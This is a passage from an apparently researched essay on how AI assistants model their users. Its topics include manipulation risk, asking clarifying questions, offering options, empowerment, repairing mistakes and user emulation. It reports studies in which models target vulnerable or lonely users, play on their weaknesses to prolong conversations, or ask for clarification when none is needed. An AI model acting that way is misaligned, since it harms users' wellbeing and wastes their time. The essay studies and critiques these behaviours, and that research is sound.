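People can feel understood by an assistant that knows very little about them. Therapy clients' sense of being understood predicted their progress better than their therapists' accuracy did. A machine can give many of the same signals of understanding. Caffier and colleagues cite several studies in which people sometimes rated relationship advice from language models as more human and empathetic than advice from people.

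An AI that knows more about its users may make them feel closer to it without helping them more. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which personalization made people more likely to see an AI system as a friend instead of a tool, and to think that AI is conscious, but had no effect on their social or emotional health.

The people who most want company may be the most open to manipulation. Yan and colleagues had language models play users in 23,400 conversations, giving each user at most one notable characteristic, and counted the messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, such as "What do you think?" About 34% of all user messages did this. The share was 13.4 percentage points higher for users with attachment anxiety (a fear that others will not be there for them) and 10.2 points higher for users who longed for company than for users with no notable characteristic.

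These simulated users may not behave like lonely people. The effect of attachment anxiety ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model simulated the user. Yan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people with more attachment anxiety trusted AI less.

Telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect them. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 correctly guessed it was an AI. People who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who believed it was human. This is only a correlation, and people may have guessed it was a machine because it argued so well. They may also find it easier to concede a point when no human is there to see it. But the result gives no sign that recognising an AI makes people resist it, so Ines may not be protected by knowing, as she presumably does, that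 her assistant isn't a person.

### Limiting what assistants infer, or what they do with it

One way to prevent this manipulation is to restrict what assistants may infer or remember about people. If an assistant never records that Ines is lonely, neither it nor anyone who buys or steals its records can use her loneliness against her next month. Limits on stored information are also easier to check than motives. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out that an answer adapted to one user is harder to inspect than a page of search results, because other people can't easily see what the assistant left out or was trying to achieve.

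The experiments suggest that such limits would prevent less manipulation than one might hope. A ban on recording vulnerability would not have stopped a model that targeted people who like red, and deleting the notes didn't stop a model that could identify its targets during conversation. Most of the persuasive power that Hackenburg and colleagues measured didn't depend on personal information. The limits would also make an assistant less helpful, because an assistant that may not infer distress can't respond to it.

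The alternative is to regulate what assistants do with the information. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation. He doubts that the everyday concept can be defined precisely, but argues that a law could work with an approximate definition of the worst kinds. Developers could also stop rewarding models for whatever pleases users or keeps them talking. Accurate partners were more supportive only when they also cared, and the closest thing to care that developers can control is the goals a model learns.

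To detect violations of rules about how an assistant may use its model of a user, an auditor could send it pairs of messages that differ only in whether the user seems lonely, then compare how often it tries to prolong the conversation. This would work better than looking at overall averages. Williams and colleagues used a similar comparison to show that their model treated the same user differently depending on a few character traits. However, such a test covers only the traits that auditors think to vary, and few would think to vary a user's favourite colour.

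Showing users the assistant's model of them is partly an example of both approaches, because they could delete what they don't want it to know and object to how it uses the rest. Users can usually read the notes an assistant stores, but those are only part of its model of them. The profile they see could also be written to flatter them. In one experiment, couples felt better about their relationship after seeing invented, flattering ratings presented as their partner's.

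Telling Ines everything would end the manipulation if manipulation means hidden influence, but it might not if manipulation means playing on a weakness. She could read "lonely, stays longer when her husband comes up" on a settings page and still find it just as hard to end the conversation. It would help her more to see how the assistant uses that note, and to be able to stop it from bringing up her husband when she says goodnight.

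## Can an assistant serve someone well without an accurate model of them?

An assistant can often work from a rough model of someone if that person supplies what the model lacks. It can ask what they want, offer options and let them choose, help them do whatever they decide, or fix its mistakes when they point them out. All four approaches rely on the person, who has limited time and doesn't notice everything.

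### Training assistants to ask

Asking people what they think works better than imagining it, but developers have often trained language models in a way that discourages questions. They reward each reply on its own, and a question looks less helpful than an answer. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small model and based its rewards on later turns as well. Another language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The reward depended on how well the result met the user's goal, how much text the conversation required and how engaging it was. A question could therefore receive a higher reward than an immediate answer based on a wrong guess.

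In a study of 201 people writing blog posts, stories or personal statements, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Simply instructing the original model to ask questions made people slightly slower, and one participant complained that it kept repeating the same questions. Even the trained model sometimes asked for information people had already given.

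Training also made the model ask more often when it didn't need to. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Results also depend on how the user is simulated during training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested this with 283 people on similar writing tasks. An assistant trained with a model only told to act like a user did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51% of comparisons. One trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. Wu and colleagues got good results with the first kind of simulator, but they used a different model and different rewards.

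A poor user simulator can also make a good question look useless. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) examined eight ambiguous cases in which a small model played the user. The model's answer matched the goal it was given in only one case, while a larger model's answers matched in all eight.

An assistant that asks better questions can ask fewer of them. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. Training raised that share from 28% to 78% when the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail. Training made almost no difference when it couldn't ask anything,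 so the assistant had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

The researchers then had 76 people describe a picture they could see, so that an image generator could reproduce it. Participants could stop answering questions whenever they liked.

| Average per picture | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
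| Time taken, in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity to the original picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote more words, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure of the burden. The similarity gains are small on a scale where identical pictures score 1. The task also suited questions unusually well, because people could find the answers by looking at the picture, whereas someone deciding whether to change careers may not have an answer yet.

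Answering questions about their preferences can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people advice on three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock. Two of the three replies broke a requirement stated in the instructions. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before getting the advice, and the replies followed their answers. One reply, for example, respected a wish to install the lock without help but recommended two-week delivery when the lock had to be in place within a week.

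Participants who had answered questions felt better understood, but they reviewed each reply for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the flawed replies unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. When the mistake concerned a subject they had been asked about, they accepted 60% of the replies, compared with 43% of the other flawed ones. They also accepted more of the correct replies (76% against 61%), so part of the effect was that they requested fewer unnecessary changes.

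At these rates, asking questions must prevent at least a quarter of an assistant's mistakes, or users will accept more flawed answers than they would without the questions (0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.75). The study can't show whether it does, because the researchers fixed the number of mistakes in advance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants double-check the parts of an answer they asked about, since users are least likely to check those.

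### Leaving the choice to the person

An adviser can be useful without knowing what someone values most. If a new job pays less but is closer to the person's elderly mother, the adviser can explain both facts and let the person weigh them. The adviser needs to know about the job, but not how much pay the person would give up to see their mother more often.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers guidance that its author calls very tentative. It describes the assistant as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". The assistant should look for alternatives when someone presents a choice as all or nothing. When the stakes are high, it should ask whether the person needs more time, information or advice from others. It may disagree, but it should do so openly and then help with what the person has decided, unless that would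 cause serious harm.

In one of the examples, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying test results. The suggested reply is to offer more options, such as a 90-day pause with clear conditions for resuming or direct talks with rival companies, and to ask what evidence would be enough to make the company stop. Forethought put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They mostly analysed the situation in detail and recommended a course of action, and rarely questioned how the person was making the decision. One author made this comparison informally, without measuring the responses.

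The main objection is that whoever selects the options also influences the choice. Suppose someone asks how to care for a father who can no longer live alone, and the assistant describes three good nursing homes. The person can choose among them but may never consider paying for a carer at home. An assistant could steer people this way without saying anything false. It could also do so by accident, since Wang and colleagues found that models left out many more useful suggestions when they had a profile of the user.

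Forethought's answer is that the assistant should be open about anything it adds that the user didn't ask for. In another example, a legislative aide asks which bills are likely to pass and would be popular with voters. The assistant answers, then says it will "flag separately" a bill on pandemic preparedness that doesn't meet those criteria but could matter enormously. The aide can then see what the assistant has added, but not what it has left out. An assistant could partly address this by saying how it chose the options and which kinds it didn't consider.

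The proposal also still requires a user model, because the assistant has to predict which remarks the user is likely to find preachy or irrelevant and hold those back. A wrong prediction would usually do less harm here than if the assistant were making the decision, but it could still lead the assistant to withhold the most important consideration from someone who seemed unreceptive.

### Widening what someone can do

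Another approach is to make it easier for someone to reach many different goals without guessing which one they have. Researchers call the quantity to increase empowerment, which is how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next. Klyubin and colleagues defined it mathematically in 2005:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later situation)

The mutual information I measures how much you learn about the resulting situation by knowing the person's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can bring about.

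Suppose a man on crutches is in a hallway with three doors too heavy for him to open. He can only stay where he is, so his empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If an assistant opens one door, he has two options, and his empowerment rises to 1 bit. If it opens all three, he has four options, or 2 bits. The assistant has helped him without knowing whether he wants the kitchen or the bedroom. But if a faulty wheelchair took him to a random room whatever he chose, his empowerment would be zero, even though he could end up in any of them.

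Du and colleagues applied this idea to assistance in 2020, with a method that estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random actions. Such work mostly stayed within simple simulated worlds and video games until Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted it for a language model that suggests computer code as a programmer types:

1. The researchers take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
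2. A language model estimates how likely each next piece of the real program was, given only the code before it.
3. The researchers keep adding pieces until the probability of the whole continuation falls below a threshold.
4. The assistant learns to write the code up to that point and then stop.

Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90% and 30%. The first three together have a probability of 84%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 25%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant writes the first three and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The idea is that predictable code involves few decisions, so writing it for someone takes little control from them.

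In a study, 14 of 18 programmers said they preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. This assistant made about a third fewer suggestions, and its suggestions were about half as long, so some programmers may simply have liked being interrupted less. But in simulations it also outperformed assistants that had learned to write short completions regardless of how predictable those completions were. All the tasks were programming puzzles, and the method is untested on assistants that carry out whole projects.

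The method still uses a model of people, but it models what programmers usually write instead of what this programmer wants. Language models have plenty of that baseline knowledge, but an unusual programmer would get worse suggestions. Unpredictable code also isn't always important. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

People do not always need more options. A person trying to stop gambling may ask their bank to block payments to betting sites because they want fewer options. Removing the block would increase their empowerment but go against what they wanted. The measure also gives a broom cupboard the same value as a kitchen, so an assistant still needs some idea of which options matter.

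Students often learn by doing predictable work, so they may also lose out when an assistant does it for them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a student asks for guidance but doesn't want to be told the answer. An assistant scores well if it provides background and support and leaves the student to work out the rest. The student may finish fewer exercises today but be able to do more later, so the result of maximising empowerment depends on how far ahead the assistant looks.

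### Repairing mistakes

An assistant can also misunderstand people more often and still serve them well if it recovers well. Therapists call a strain or breakdown in their working relationship with a client a rupture. The client may argue, or may just go quiet and agree with everything. In 2018, Eubanks, Muran and Safran pooled 11 studies with 1,314 clients and found a correlation of 0.29 between repairing ruptures and how well clients did. How empathic a therapist seems has a similar correlation with how well clients do, while how accurately therapists judge their clients has a much weaker one.

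This doesn't prove that repair helps clients improve, because a rupture may be easier to repair with a client who is already improving. When Eubanks and colleagues pooled six studies of training therapists to repair ruptures, the benefit was small and could have been due to chance. Still, a therapist who learns an explanation is wrong can look for a better one, as Mark's therapist did when she finally turned to his childhood.

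Language models can also make good use of corrections, which replaced many questions in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test. But corrections don't always work. Wu and colleagues describe a simulated user who wanted a program to split a text file into words. The original model assumed that the program should also remove common words such as "the". The user corrected its assumptions, but the final program was still wrong. This is a single example with a small, older model.

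Users can only correct mistakes they notice, and they may not correct all of those. Zheng and colleagues later showed participants each planted mistake and asked whether they had spotted it. Participants had left the flawed paragraph unchanged for 92% of the mistakes they said they had missed and 24% of those they said they had spotted. People may misremember what they noticed, but some probably saw the mistake and decided it wasn't worth reporting. An assistant that treats silence as approval would count these people as satisfied, along with those who missed the mistake.

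Repair is therefore a good substitute for accuracy only when the user can both see a mistake and undo it.

### The case for emulating the user

Asking, offering options and waiting for corrections all take up the user's time. In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) argues that this will become a serious limit as AI gets faster. A programmer who must review everything can supervise perhaps ten copies of an assistant, but not 10,000. If people can't delegate more than they can check, employers will have a strong reason to replace them with systems that don't wait for human input.

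Branwen's solution is a "guardian angel", a language model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences as closely as possible. It would train continually on that person's emails, notes and conversations, so a correction would change the model itself instead of becoming a note that it might overlook. Several versions of the model would consider each decision, and if they disagreed, it would ask the person. It would ask most of its questions early on, and eventually only a few hard ones a day.

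Such a model could have advantages over a general-purpose assistant. It could recognise an out-of-character instruction, such as a request to send its user's passwords to a stranger, as suspicious. It would also have less reason to steer people towards the tastes of an average user or the interests of the company that made it. This is a serious reply to the other approaches, because an assistant that doesn't know what someone values must still use some set of values to choose which questions to ask and which options to mention.

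*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* adds a safety argument. If a model's task is to predict what its user would produce with more time or money, its behaviour can be compared with a real person's, and it should deceive people only if the user would. According to the post, though, the comparison weakens as the imagined resources grow. We can check what someone would write in an afternoon, but nobody knows what they would write if they spent a year on an email to their manager.

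It is uncertain whether anyone can build such a close emulation. Branwen was still planning a first prototype in summer 2026, so the proposal has no results yet. Digital twins, the nearest thing researchers have tested, are much better at capturing what people have in common than what sets them apart. Branwen would reply that most twins are only shown information about a person, not trained on it, and that a well-chosen series of questions would reveal far more than old emails. Park and colleagues' twins did improve with extra training, but that training used other people's answers to the same questions.

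The accuracy required would also be very high. Branwen suggests that this approach could make an assistant more than 99% autonomous. But an assistant that made 10,000 decisions a day and referred 1% of them to its user would still ask 100 questions a day. To ask only five, it would have to settle 99.95% of decisions alone and correctly judge which ones were safe to settle.

A faithful emulation would also share its user's blind spots. If someone always underestimates how long a job will take, their assistant would too, and a second opinion is useful only if its mistakes are different. Branwen wants the emulation to produce what the user would have produced, "but better", and to help them develop their ideals. But to improve on someone's judgement, the assistant has to know which of their habits they would want to keep, and it can't determine that from their past behaviour.

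Even in this proposal, Branwen says that an assistant that never asks questions is untrustworthy, and expects the assistant to learn mostly from the user's answers and corrections. The disagreement is about whether questions and corrections should remain a normal part of using an assistant or mostly serve to build a model accurate enough that they are rarely needed.

### What developers ask of their models

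Developers' published guidance combines inference with respect for the user's choices. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has been organised around five values since its October 2026 revision. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that. Human agency is a separate value. Models have to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. All of this applies within limits that OpenAI sets.

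Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should find the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants. It should also consider the user's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own life. If it disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can say so and then do it their way.

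Both documents therefore call for some accuracy about what people mean, while giving a good deal of authority to what they say. Models don't always behave as intended. In the coding sessions that Ruan and colleagues examined, for example, assistants usually failed to deal with incomplete or mistaken instructions.
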